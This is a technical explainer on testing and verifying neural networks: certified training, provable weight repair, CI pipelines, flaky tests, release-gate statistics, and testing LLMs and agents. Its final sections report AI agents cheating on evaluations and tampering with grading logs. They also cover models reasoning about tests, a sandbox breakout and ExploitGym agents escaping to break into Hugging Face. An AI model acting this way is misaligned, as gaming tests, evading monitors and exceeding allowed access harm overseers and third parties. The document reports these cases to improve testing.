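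Certified training, which makes proofs about a network easier, can greatly reduce its accuracy. Three CIFAR-10 networks trained this way in Kaulen's tests of α,β-CROWN had accuracies of 57.2 to 85.4 percent, compared with 91.7 to 92.8 percent for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers that Yang and colleagues started with. The network designs differ, so training may not explain the whole gap. Kaulen's tests used only small images, which leaves certified training far less tested on large models than ordinary retraining.

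Certified training also covers a narrow range of requirements, mainly robustness. Differentiable logic is more flexible because it turns a written rule into a penalty. For example, the rule "a must not exceed b" can become max(0, a − b), which is zero when the rule holds and grows as a rises above b. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as the weakest form of training for a property, since a small total penalty does not prove that the rule always holds. They also warn that the property used in training can differ from the one the verifier checks, even for simple robustness.

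Using a full solver during training can give a guarantee, but it can also make training much slower. DeepSaDe, which uses a solver to set the weights of the last layer, can take 500 times as long as training with a penalty, according to Tao and Thakur. At that rate, a run that takes 3 hours with a penalty would take about 62 days.

### Repairing the weights directly

Provable repair looks for a small change to a trained network's weights that makes the network satisfy stated conditions. The conditions may cover a list of inputs or every input in a region.

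WARP, the method from Hsu and colleagues, corrects a model's errors on a list of texts by changing one layer, just before the final classifier. For each of these texts, the correct class must score at least 1 point more than any other. For a second list of texts that the model already gets right, the original answer must stay ahead by at least 0.3.

The scores do not depend linearly on the changed weights, so WARP uses a linear approximation around the current weights and solves for the smallest change that meets the conditions. It then updates the approximation and solves again, which took four to six rounds in the experiments. Success is not guaranteed in advance, but once the procedure finishes, the program can check each listed text on the actual network.

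WARP corrected every answer that Hsu and colleagues set out to repair, between 47 and 108 per model, and preserved every answer on the second list, which had 200 or 800 texts. The table shows how WARP and retraining all the layers performed on texts from neither list. "Ordinary" texts are those that the prepared model classified correctly before the repair, and "attacked" texts are new ones that an attack had altered.

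| Task and model | Ordinary, WARP | Ordinary, retraining | Attacked, WARP | Attacked, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 91.4% | 93.6% | 69.0% | 50.2% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 92.7% | 93.8% | 64.7% | 56.7% |
| Inference, DistilBERT | 83.8% | 80.8% | 44.1% | 36.3% |
| Inference, BERT | 86.2% | 87.4% | 47.9% | 40.1% |

WARP resisted new attacks better than retraining did and lost about as many correct answers on ordinary texts. Its guarantee did not cover texts outside the two lists. When Hsu and colleagues removed the list of answers to preserve, accuracy on ordinary texts fell almost to zero. WARP also certifies a small region around each repaired text, but this region is defined by changes to the numbers entering the repaired layer, so it does not show which words a user could change safely.

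PRoViT repairs vision transformers by combining ordinary retraining with linear programming. *RepTran* (2026) compares three versions of it with a search-based repair method that offers no proof. The version using only linear programming corrected more errors than the search-based method, but it also made 22 percent more correct answers wrong on average, took longer and ran out of time on five of nine benchmarks from one image dataset. The version using only retraining was faster but overfitted to the failures it was repairing.

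A proof over a region is harder to obtain because the new weights have to work for inputs that nobody has listed. PREPARED, the method from Tao and Thakur, computes bounds on the network's output while leaving some weights as unknowns. Suppose a unit outputs wx, with w = 2 and x between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output must not exceed 2. At present it can reach 2.2. The program needs

0.9w ≤ 2 and 1.1w ≤ 2

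and the smallest change that satisfies both lowers w to about 1.818. These conditions are linear in w, so a standard solver can find the answer quickly. In deeper networks, PREPARED keeps the problem linear by changing the weights of only one layer and the biases of that layer and later ones.

PREPARED repaired networks to satisfy each of 423 single properties from the 2022 competition, taking no more than 45 seconds for each. When Tao and Thakur required a network to satisfy all its listed properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases, with a limit of one hour each. They also used it on BERT by changing only the last layers. Repairing whole regions is a much stronger result than repairing listed inputs, but it covers only the regions requested, and the network's answers elsewhere can still change.

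Researchers have applied provable repair to larger models by narrowing what they prove. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur edited versions of the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They proved conditions on the models' gradients, which measure how strongly each part of an input affects the answer, but only for listed inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) describes certificates that cover entire regions of inputs, but defines them for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The paper uses exact arithmetic for the proof and estimates that rounding could change the running program's output by about 10⁻¹³, so a small safety margin would cover the difference.

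In the running example, at 45 seconds per property, the team could make 640 separate repairs in eight hours. But a later repair could undo an earlier one unless the solver considered their conditions together. The team would also have to repeat its other tests on the repaired model. After the next night's retraining, it would have to recheck the same properties and repair any that failed.

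## Running the tests in an automated pipeline

The team in the running example has to retest its model after every retraining or repair, and it can't rely on someone to start each tool by hand every night. Software teams automate this work through continuous integration. Developers add changes to a shared code base at least once a day, and each change triggers a build and a set of tests. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) describe what they believe is the first such system for machine learning.

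Researchers have paid less attention to running tests in an automated pipeline than to the tests themselves. In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) found a lot of research on testing a model by itself but little on testing it as part of a larger system. They say this leads practitioners to improvise.

### What the tools need

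An accuracy test needs only the model's answers, but a fuzzer that measures coverage also needs its activations, and a gradient attack needs its gradients. A model compiled for release often returns only the final scores, because compiling can merge layers and discard the values between them. The team therefore has to run the fuzzer and the attack on the training version and check that each failure also occurs in the released version.

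For most verifiers, the pipeline has to export the model to ONNX. The export can fail if ONNX has no equivalent for one of the model's operations, and a verifier may not support every ONNX operation. In the 2025 verification competition, the developers of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered their tools for all 25 benchmarks, while nnenum's developers chose 12 and CORA's chose nine, though missing support is only one possible reason for skipping a benchmark. If a company's own model uses an unsupported operation, the company has to add the missing support, find another verifier or replace the operation, and replacing it changes the network. The pipeline should try the export whenever someone changes the network's design, so that an export failure doesn't first appear in a nightly run.

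To run unattended, a verifier needs scripts like those Kaulen and colleagues required for the competition, which install the tool, obtain its licences, prepare each problem and run the tool on it with a time limit. Some tools need Gurobi or MATLAB licences, and PyRAT has a closed-source licence of its own. If a licence allows only one copy to run at a time, adding machines won't speed up the proofs.

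Training, fuzzing and proofs may all compete for the same GPU. If training finishes an hour late, the team has seven hours for testing instead of eight. Some verifiers can run on a machine without a GPU. PyRAT came third in 2025 on a rented computer with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, so a team with a similar machine could run proofs there while using its GPU for fuzzing.

Storage can also become a problem. If the team makes 1,000 changes to each of 2,000 seed images, it creates 2 million images, which take up about 300 gigabytes in uncompressed colour at 224 by 224 pixels. To save space, the team can keep only the images that the model fails on, along with the seed image, the list of changes and the random numbers used to make each one. If there are 300 of these failing images, they take up about 45 megabytes. To repeat a failure later, the team also needs the exact model, the library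 versions and the type of GPU.

Finally, someone has to work out what caused each failure. The cause may be a wrong label, an invalid image, a mistake in the scaling code, a verifier bug or a real weakness in the model, and different people fix each of these. At five minutes per failure, sorting 200 takes almost 17 hours. The team should group similar failures first and name one person to assign each group to whoever can fix it.

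### Why a search is harder to automate

Houben and colleagues wrote that methods that work in rounds need tight integration into the testing workflow. An accuracy test needs less integration because each image can be tested independently. If the test crashes after 6,000 images, it can resume at image 6,001, and ten computers can each test 1,000 images without exchanging data.

A fuzzer builds up a corpus as it runs, so it needs a recent copy after a crash. Ten fuzzers on separate computers will repeat much of each other's work unless they regularly exchange inputs. A concolic tool has to pass data back and forth between the network and a solver, which may run on different machines.

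Retraining adds another step, because the activations stored with last night's corpus came from the old weights. The fuzzer has to run the whole corpus through the new model before it can detect new behaviour. At 5 milliseconds per input, this takes 500 seconds for 100,000 stored inputs.

### When the same test gives different results

Because two runs of the same training code produce different models, a pipeline can reject a new model by chance. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, a pipeline that rejects any model more than 0.5 points worse than last night's will reject about one model in eight even when nothing in the training setup has changed.

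A program can repeat its random choices if it starts from the same number, called a random seed. The team has to set this seed in every library that makes random choices, and even then some variation can remain. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and may combine their results in whatever order they finish, so rounding can give the same image slightly different activations. These differences can change the coverage if a unit's weighted sum is almost zero, or change whether an image passes the test if two classes nearly tie. Some libraries can force a fixed order, but the program usually runs slower.

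Time limits can also make proof results vary between runs. A proof that takes 58 seconds one night may take 62 the next and exceed a 60-second limit. The pipeline should therefore record "undecided" separately from "counterexample found".

Developers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. Even rare random failures are a nuisance in a large suite. If 50 tests each fail randomly and independently in 1 percent of runs, at least one will fail in about 39 percent of runs of the suite.

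### How common flaky tests are

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) covers 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects of all kinds. Repeated runs exposed 7,571 flaky tests (0.9 percent) in 4.5 percent of the projects. The study cites a report that Google spends 2 to 16 percent of its testing resources rerunning flaky tests. Rerunning a test until it passes is risky because the occasional failure may come from a real bug.

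Flaky tests often fail together. In *Systemic Flakiness* (2025), a study of ordinary software, 75 percent of flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail at the same time, averaging 13.5 tests each. A team may therefore see failures on fewer than the 39 percent of nights given above, but more failures on each of those nights. Fixing one cause may also repair a whole cluster. The paper cites an industrial case study in which developers spent up to 1.28 percent of their time repairing flaky tests.

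Randomness in machine-learning algorithms is an additional source of flaky tests. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, searched 345 projects and found 75 bug reports or code changes in which developers had fixed flaky tests. In 45 of them, the cause was randomness in an algorithm, usually during training. One test trained a model to play a simple game and required an average score above 20. Because the model sometimes chose random moves, its score occasionally fell below 20 even when the code had no fault.

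Rounding and other floating-point problems caused five of the 75 cases, and special hardware caused one. These figures don't show how often hardware makes tests flaky, because Dutta and colleagues counted only problems that developers had noticed, described in certain words and fixed.

The most common fix was to adjust the limit in the test. This stops false alarms, but it can let real faults through. In *FASER*, Xia, Dutta and colleagues examined 87 tests with random results from 22 machine-learning projects and found that 23 had limits that were too loose. One test checked an attack on a classifier and passed if the classifier's accuracy under attack was below 0.5. When the researchers changed a minus sign to a plus sign in the attack code, the attack became weaker, but the test still passed. Their tool recommended lowering the limit to 0.29.

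FASER chooses a limit by running each test many times, both on the correct code and on copies with deliberate faults. It then looks for the limit that catches the most faults while the correct code still passes more than 99 percent of the time. For the 23 tests, the tighter limits raised the average chance of catching a fault by about 16 percentage points. Developers accepted 14 of the 19 changes that Xia and colleagues proposed, and the other five were awaiting a decision.

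Fixing the random seed would also have stopped the false alarms, but Xia and colleagues warn that it can hide faults that only other random inputs expose. Dutta and colleagues built FLASH, a tool that instead runs each test with many seeds. It found 11 previously unreported flaky tests, and developers confirmed 10.

These repeated runs take time. Xia and colleagues cite earlier research in which tests with random results already account for more than 31 percent of test suites' running time. Developers often choose needlessly slow settings for such tests, and *TERA* (2021) describes a way to shorten them without making them flakier. Flaky results are also common in driving simulators. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that a classifier could identify flaky tests from a single run. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and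 false alarms, were 82 to 96 percent across three test setups.

The team in the running example can save each night's random seeds and rerun only the tests that fail. If a failed test passes on the second run, the pipeline should report it as flaky instead of passed. For tests that depend on training, the team could train the same model several times and base the tests' limits on the spread of results.

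### How many labels a release gate needs

A release gate is a rule that decides whether a new model may go into use, such as "accuracy must be at least 90 percent". The test set is only a sample, so the measured accuracy differs somewhat from the true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large difference. If the n test images are independent random examples of what the model will see, then

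P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the margin of error. To keep the chance of exceeding it to at most δ, the team sets the right-hand side equal to δ. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(2/δ), so

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a risk of one in a thousand (δ = 0.001), ln(2,000) is about 7.6, and the team needs about 38,000 labelled images. Halving the margin requires four times as many images. With its 10,000 images, the team has a margin of about 1.95 points. A model that scores 91 percent might therefore have a true accuracy below 90 percent.

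Showing that a new model is better than the old one is even harder. For each image, the difference between their results can be −1, 0 or 1, which is twice the range of a single right-or-wrong result, so the required number of labels rises fourfold, to about 152,000.

The system built by Renggli and colleagues, ease.ml/ci, reduces this number by using the fact that successive models usually agree on most images. If both give the same answer, the image adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. When the models disagree on at most a fraction p of images, Bennett's inequality gives a smaller requirement:

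n = ln(4/δ) / (p × h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

The formula has a 4 instead of a 2 because the system uses half of the permitted risk to check that p is small. This check can use unlabelled images because it only compares the two models' predictions.

If the models disagree on at most 10 percent of images, the formula gives about 21,900 images for a margin of one point and a risk of one in 10,000. People need to label only the 2,190 or so on which the models disagree, which takes about three hours at five seconds per label.

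By the same formula, a small gain on the test set is weak evidence of improvement. In an earlier example, the new model corrected 80 errors and introduced 60, for a gain of 0.2 points on 10,000 images. Even if the team knew that no more than 1.4 percent of all answers changed, the margin would be about 0.5 points at a risk of one in a thousand, so the new model could be slightly worse than the old one.

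Renggli and colleagues tried ease.ml/ci on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labelled examples for a margin of two points, but the organisers had published only 5,509. These were enough for ease.ml/ci because successive models disagreed on no more than 10 percent of the examples. It selected the seventh model instead of the eighth. That choice matched the models' accuracy on the test data but not the developers' own measurements.

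These guarantees cover average accuracy on images from the same source as the test set. The 2019 system could not detect when the images in use had changed. A model could also pass the gate while doing worse on a small group of images, such as pedestrians at night, so the team would need a separate gate for each group that matters.

### Using the same test set again

A test set becomes less reliable each time developers see a result from it. If they keep adjusting the model until it passes, it may eventually pass by luck.

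When developers see only "pass" or "fail", H tests can produce 2^H different histories, and each history might lead them to build a different model. To keep its guarantee across all of them, ease.ml/ci replaces δ with δ/2^H in its sample-size formula. For 32 tests, 2^32 is more than 4 billion, but the formula uses its logarithm, so the increase in sample size is manageable. If developers never see the results, δ/H is enough.

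The table shows how many examples Renggli and colleagues' system needs to test 32 models with a margin of one point and a risk of one in 10,000. They use a one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality for the first two rows, so those figures are slightly lower than the formula above would give.

| Release gate | Results hidden from developers | Results shown to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is above a fixed limit | 63,381 | 156,956 |
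| New model is better than the old one | 267,385 | 641,684 |
| Same, if at most 10% of answers change | about 29,000 | about 67,000 |

A third option is to show developers the results but replace the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, they have seen only "fail" results, so they have learned little that could help them. This needs no more examples than hiding the results does, but a test set may last for only a few models.

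The system counts the models evaluated on each test set and alerts developers when the set reaches its limit and must be replaced. Developers can then use the old test images to build new models. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 models practical, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. They later described another system for managing overfitting to the test set in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019).

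If the team in the running example used the same 10,000 images for 32 nights and reacted to each result, its margin would grow from 1.95 to about 3.9 points. A fully automatic retraining job doesn't react to the results, but the people who maintain it probably do.

### Reusing an old proof

A verifier can use a proof about the previous night's model to guide its search on the new one, though the proof itself doesn't apply to the new model. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that does this for networks with the same structure but different weights.

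A branch-and-bound verifier's splits form a tree of cases. In the paper's small example, the first proof required bounds for nine cases, including four that the verifier split further. For the changed network, IVAN can start by computing new bounds for the five final cases. It also removes splits that barely helped the first time, which leaves only three cases. If the new bounds aren't tight enough, it splits those cases again. An outdated tree can waste time but can't cause a false proof, because IVAN calculates every bound from the new weights.

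Ugare and colleagues found that IVAN gave an average speed-up over starting again of 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speed-up. Easy proofs gained little or became slightly slower. The table shows the average speed-up on five image classifiers for each change to the weights. A figure below 1 means that IVAN was slower than starting again.

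| Change to the weights | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Shortened to 16 bits | 1.87–4.43 |
| Shortened to 8 bits | 1.25–2.02 |
| Random changes of 2% | 1.29–1.97 |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.57–1.57 |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.57–1.05 |

The method therefore suits a compressed or lightly adjusted model. It probably won't help if the team trains from new random weights every night, because a unit in the new network may do something different from the unit in the same position in the old one. If the team continues training from last night's weights, the changes may be small enough for the method to help. The classifiers tested had fewer than 10,000 units each. Ugare and colleagues also didn't compare IVAN with α,β-CROWN, the strongest current verifier, so a team can't assume the same speedup over it.

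A verifier can also reuse work within one nightly run. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records combinations of on and off units that the verifier has already ruled out. Those combinations remain impossible when the next question about the same network covers a smaller region. The method made the Marabou verifier up to 1.9 times faster on tasks such as finding the largest region around an image in which the network's answer stays the same.

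### Proving that two versions agree

Differential verification compares two networks directly. It tries to prove that their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a region:

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε

If a verifier computes limits on each network's output separately and subtracts them, the resulting limit on their difference is usually far too loose. Suppose the old network computes 1.9x and the new one 2x, with x between −2 and 2. The old output lies between −3.8 and 3.8 and the new one between −4 and 4, so subtracting the limits allows a difference of up to 7.8, although the actual difference, 0.1x, is never larger than 0.2.

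*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) avoids most of this looseness by tracking the difference between matching units through every layer. In an example comparing a small network with a copy that has rounded weights, limits computed separately for each network allow differences from −21.83 to 21.12. NeuroDiff narrows the range to between −1.65 and 1.18.

A proof of agreement can also extend an old proof to a new model. Suppose the team has proved that "bus" scores at least 0.5 more than any other class throughout a region. If no score changes by more than 0.1 in the new model, that margin can shrink by at most 0.2, so "bus" still scores at least 0.3 more than any other class. This works only if the margin in the old proof is large enough.

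Paulsen and Wang tested NeuroDiff on 49 networks, comparing each with a copy whose weights were shortened from 32 to 16 bits. It was up to 1,000 times faster than an earlier tool, ReluDiff. With a strict limit on the difference between the networks' outputs, it completed 53 more of the 142 ACAS Xu proofs than ReluDiff did. Both tools are differential verifiers, so these results don't show how much time a team would save by proving that a new model agrees with the old one instead of verifying the new model from scratch.

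The time also rises quickly with the size of the region. On a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden units, NeuroDiff completed 100 proofs in four minutes when 15 pixels could take any value. With 27 pixels, it completed only 83 and needed almost 14 hours in total. ReluDiff completed none of those.

Later researchers have extended the approach, with mixed results. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) reports that tracking differences did not help prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. When two classes have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The paper instead proposes a property based on the network's confidence, which is easier to prove by tracking differences. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies similar calculations to global robustness, which concerns one network's answers to pairs of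 similar inputs.

Like IVAN, NeuroDiff requires two networks with the same structure and works best when their weights are close. It is therefore better suited to comparing a trained model with its compressed version than to comparing successive models that were trained independently.

### Fitting the jobs into eight hours

The team in the running example has one GPU and 28,800 seconds. It can fit one version of each main test into the night:

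| Job | Amount of work | Time | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 images | 50 s | 0.2% |
| Comparison with two reference models | 20,000 inferences | 100 s | 0.3% |
| Transformations | 100 versions of each image | 5,000 s | 17.4% |
| Fuzzing | 1,000 changes to each of 2,000 seeds | 10,000 s | 34.7% |
| Proofs | 220 images, up to 60 s each | 13,200 s | 45.8% |
| Spare time | | 450 s | 1.6% |

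The proofs take almost half the night and cover 2.2 percent of the test images, while the fuzzer starts from 20 percent of them. If some proofs finish early, the verifier can move on to more images.

The seven and a half spare minutes have to cover loading the model, exporting it and copying files, and a single crash could use them up. Each job therefore needs its own time limit, and the pipeline should shorten the fuzzing or the proofs if training finishes late. Running the accuracy test first also saves time, because a badly trained model will fail it within a minute and the team can skip the remaining tests.

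If the proofs ran on a separate computer, the GPU could use the 13,200 seconds to fuzz another 2,640 seeds, while the other computer could attempt 480 proofs in the full eight hours. Incremental verification might also help if the team continues training from the previous weights. A speed-up of 2.4 times would raise the number of proofs in the original budget from 220 to 528, though Ugare and colleagues measured that speed-up on much smaller networks.

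### What to run and when

Some tests are quick enough to run after every change to the code or data. When a developer edits the scaling code, for example, the pipeline can retest the current model without retraining it. The accuracy test and the comparison take 150 seconds, and rerunning 5,000 failures saved from earlier nights takes another 25. The pipeline can also check that the model still exports to ONNX.

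The transformations, fuzzing and selected proofs belong in the nightly run. The pipeline can block a release if the model fails the accuracy gate, gets too many of the approved images wrong or has a confirmed counterexample to an essential property. It shouldn't block a release just because the fuzzer found new failures, since some of the fuzzed images may be invalid. Someone can review these failures before the release decision, or leave them until morning and accept the risk that one of them shows a serious error.

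Slower jobs can wait for a major release, such as a new network design or an upgrade of the software library. The team can then run concolic tests on units that the fuzzer never switched on, allow several days for proofs and test the library itself. The team also needs a fresh test set. Running 38,000 new images through the model takes just over three minutes, but a person labelling them at five seconds each would need about 53 hours.

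## Testing large language models and agents

An image classifier gives the same answer for the same image, apart from rare rounding effects, but a large language model usually gives varying answers to the same prompt. The language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and takes many steps towards a goal.

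Several methods for testing image classifiers don't work for large language models. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most about 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Limiting how much an input may change also means little for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request. Two models can give equally good answers with almost no sentences in common, so a program can't find real disagreements by comparing the words.

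### Many runs for one prompt

If a prompt produces an unacceptable answer in 1 percent of runs, a single run will miss the problem 99 times out of 100. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Suppose the team in the running example also maintains a chat assistant and has 10,000 test prompts for it. Each answer takes 5 seconds, and the GPU can generate 50 at once. One run of every prompt takes 1,000 seconds, so 300 runs would take about 83 hours. In the 8-hour window, the team can run each prompt 28 times, which would expose a failure that occurs in 1 percent of a prompt's runs only about a quarter of the time.

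A team can save time by rerunning only the prompts that failed. On a set of 10,000 prompts, one assistant might always fail on the same 100 and never on the others, while another has a 1 percent chance of failing on each prompt. A single run gives about 100 failures for both. If the team then reruns the failed prompts, the first assistant will fail on all 100 again and the second on about one.

Developers can make test results easier to repeat by having the model always pick the most probable token, but users who receive randomly chosen tokens may see failures that the test never produces. If the team keeps the randomness, it can't require every saved prompt to pass. With 5,000 saved prompts that each fail in 0.1 percent of runs, about five will fail on a typical night, and requiring all of them to pass would block more than 99 percent of releases.

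Agents take longer to test because one run can last for hours, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to do something harmful. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a harmful action, about 18 percent of runs will contain at least one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

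### What outside testers can reach

Outside testers often lack white-box access to a model, including its weights, and work through an API that accepts prompts and returns outputs. They can sample outputs and search for failures, but they usually can't run gradient attacks or measure coverage.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had better access than most when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It could query the final model and a version it calls "railfree", and read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. But METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR reports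 that this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Errors by the judge

The oracle problem recurs with every output, because someone has to decide whether each answer is acceptable. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 167 hours to read 10,000 answers, so developers often use another language model as the judge.

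Suppose 1 percent of outputs are real failures, and the judge catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of good outputs.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Fewer than one flag in six is a real failure. A team that reports the share of flagged outputs as the failure rate will publish 5.85 percent, almost six times the true figure. If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the estimate:

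true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, the correction gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct failure rate. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate. If the judge actually flags 5.5 percent of good outputs, the same 585 flags imply a failure rate of about 0.4 percent, and if it flags 4.5 percent, they imply about 1.6 percent. To measure a false-flag rate of 5 percent to within half a point, with 95 percent confidence, the team needs people to check about 7,300 good outputs.

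Judge errors also hide improvements. If a new version halves the true failure rate to 0.5 percent, the expected number of flags falls only from 585 to about 543. Chance alone can easily produce a difference that large between two runs of 10,000 outputs.

The team could use a second judge to confirm each flag. If the two judges' errors are independent and equally common, about 106 flags remain, of which 81 are real. Human reviewers then have far fewer flags to check, but the pair misses 19 of the 100 failures instead of 10. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the second judge would remove fewer false flags.

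People also make mistakes when they review automated warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks of the company's model-training tasks. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than necessary. This mistake is more likely when many warnings are false, because reviewers get used to dismissing them.

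An agent can also tamper with the grading. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI describes agents that tried to hide how they had obtained an answer by altering their outputs or message logs. None of the attempts OpenAI found to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. An image classifier can't tamper with its grading, so teams that move from classifiers to agents have to start protecting the grader and the records, in addition to choosing a good grader.

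### How a scoring rule changes a result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR estimates a model's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

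The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
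|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Each rule for scoring cheating has a defect. Counting it as failure may penalise the model on tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

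METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a team should decide on the wording and the scoring rule before a test and report the results under alternative wordings and rules.

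### Automated searches for failures

Adversarial testing of language models often uses a second model to write the prompts. The target model responds, a judge model scores the response, and the attacking model uses the score to write the next prompt. This resembles fuzzing, but the changes can be meaningful rewordings instead of random noise. A search with 1,000 starting points and 20 rounds each needs 60,000 model calls, because every round calls all three models. At an assumed price of one cent per call, this costs $600. Checking the flagged answers could cost more. If almost all of the 20,000 answers are good, a judge that wrongly flags 5 percent of good answers will produce close to 1,000 false alarms.

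The true number may be even higher. The attacking model repeats whatever the judge flags, so it can learn to produce harmless answers that the judge flags by mistake. Image generators cause a similar problem when they alter an image so that its correct label changes.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a March 2026 method called abstractive red-teaming, which looks for categories of user requests that reliably lead a model to act out of character. A category is more useful to developers than a single odd prompt because they can write new examples from it and check whether the failure recurs. Another project from the same month measures how easy it is to tell automated audits from real use, and whether giving the auditing model real deployment resources makes the audits more convincing.

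Realism matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR finds the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less of this misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

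A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found an existing fault. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its assistant has a certain serious fault. An empty result lowers that chance to about 11 percent if the search detects such faults half the time, and to about 1 percent if it detects them 95 percent of the time. The team can estimate this detection rate by running the search on models with planted faults.

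Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, misbehaved less. The simulations can therefore expose severe misbehaviour of this type, so the milder results for the other models are some evidence that they are less prone to it. The experiment doesn't show how often the simulations would miss a subtler fault. Another language model also invented the results of every action, so the simulations may have differed from a real setting in ways that the tested model could notice.

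Audits before release can miss severe misalignment. After several Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In a separate study of automated alignment research, Anthropic calls such audits "only proxies" for real-world misalignment and notes that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to cover.

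### When a test escapes

An agent with tools can damage real systems during a test, whereas a wrong answer from an image classifier harms nobody. Developers also often switch off an agent's safeguards to measure what it can do. Repeated sampling adds to the risk. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox on each run, a team that makes 10,000 runs has a 63 percent chance of at least one escape.

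In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to the OpenAI technical report, the agents exchanged messages through a shared service for downloading software packages and, from 8 July, used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for solutions to their tasks, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

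Faults in the test contributed to the escape. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An impossible task is a kind of invalid test input for an agent, and it can do more harm than an unrecognisable image.

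Some tasks were impossible only because the agents were isolated. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but its sandbox blocked internet access. The agent tried to get around the block through the package service. Blocking the internet without rewriting the tasks that depend on it can therefore encourage the behaviour that the block is meant to prevent.

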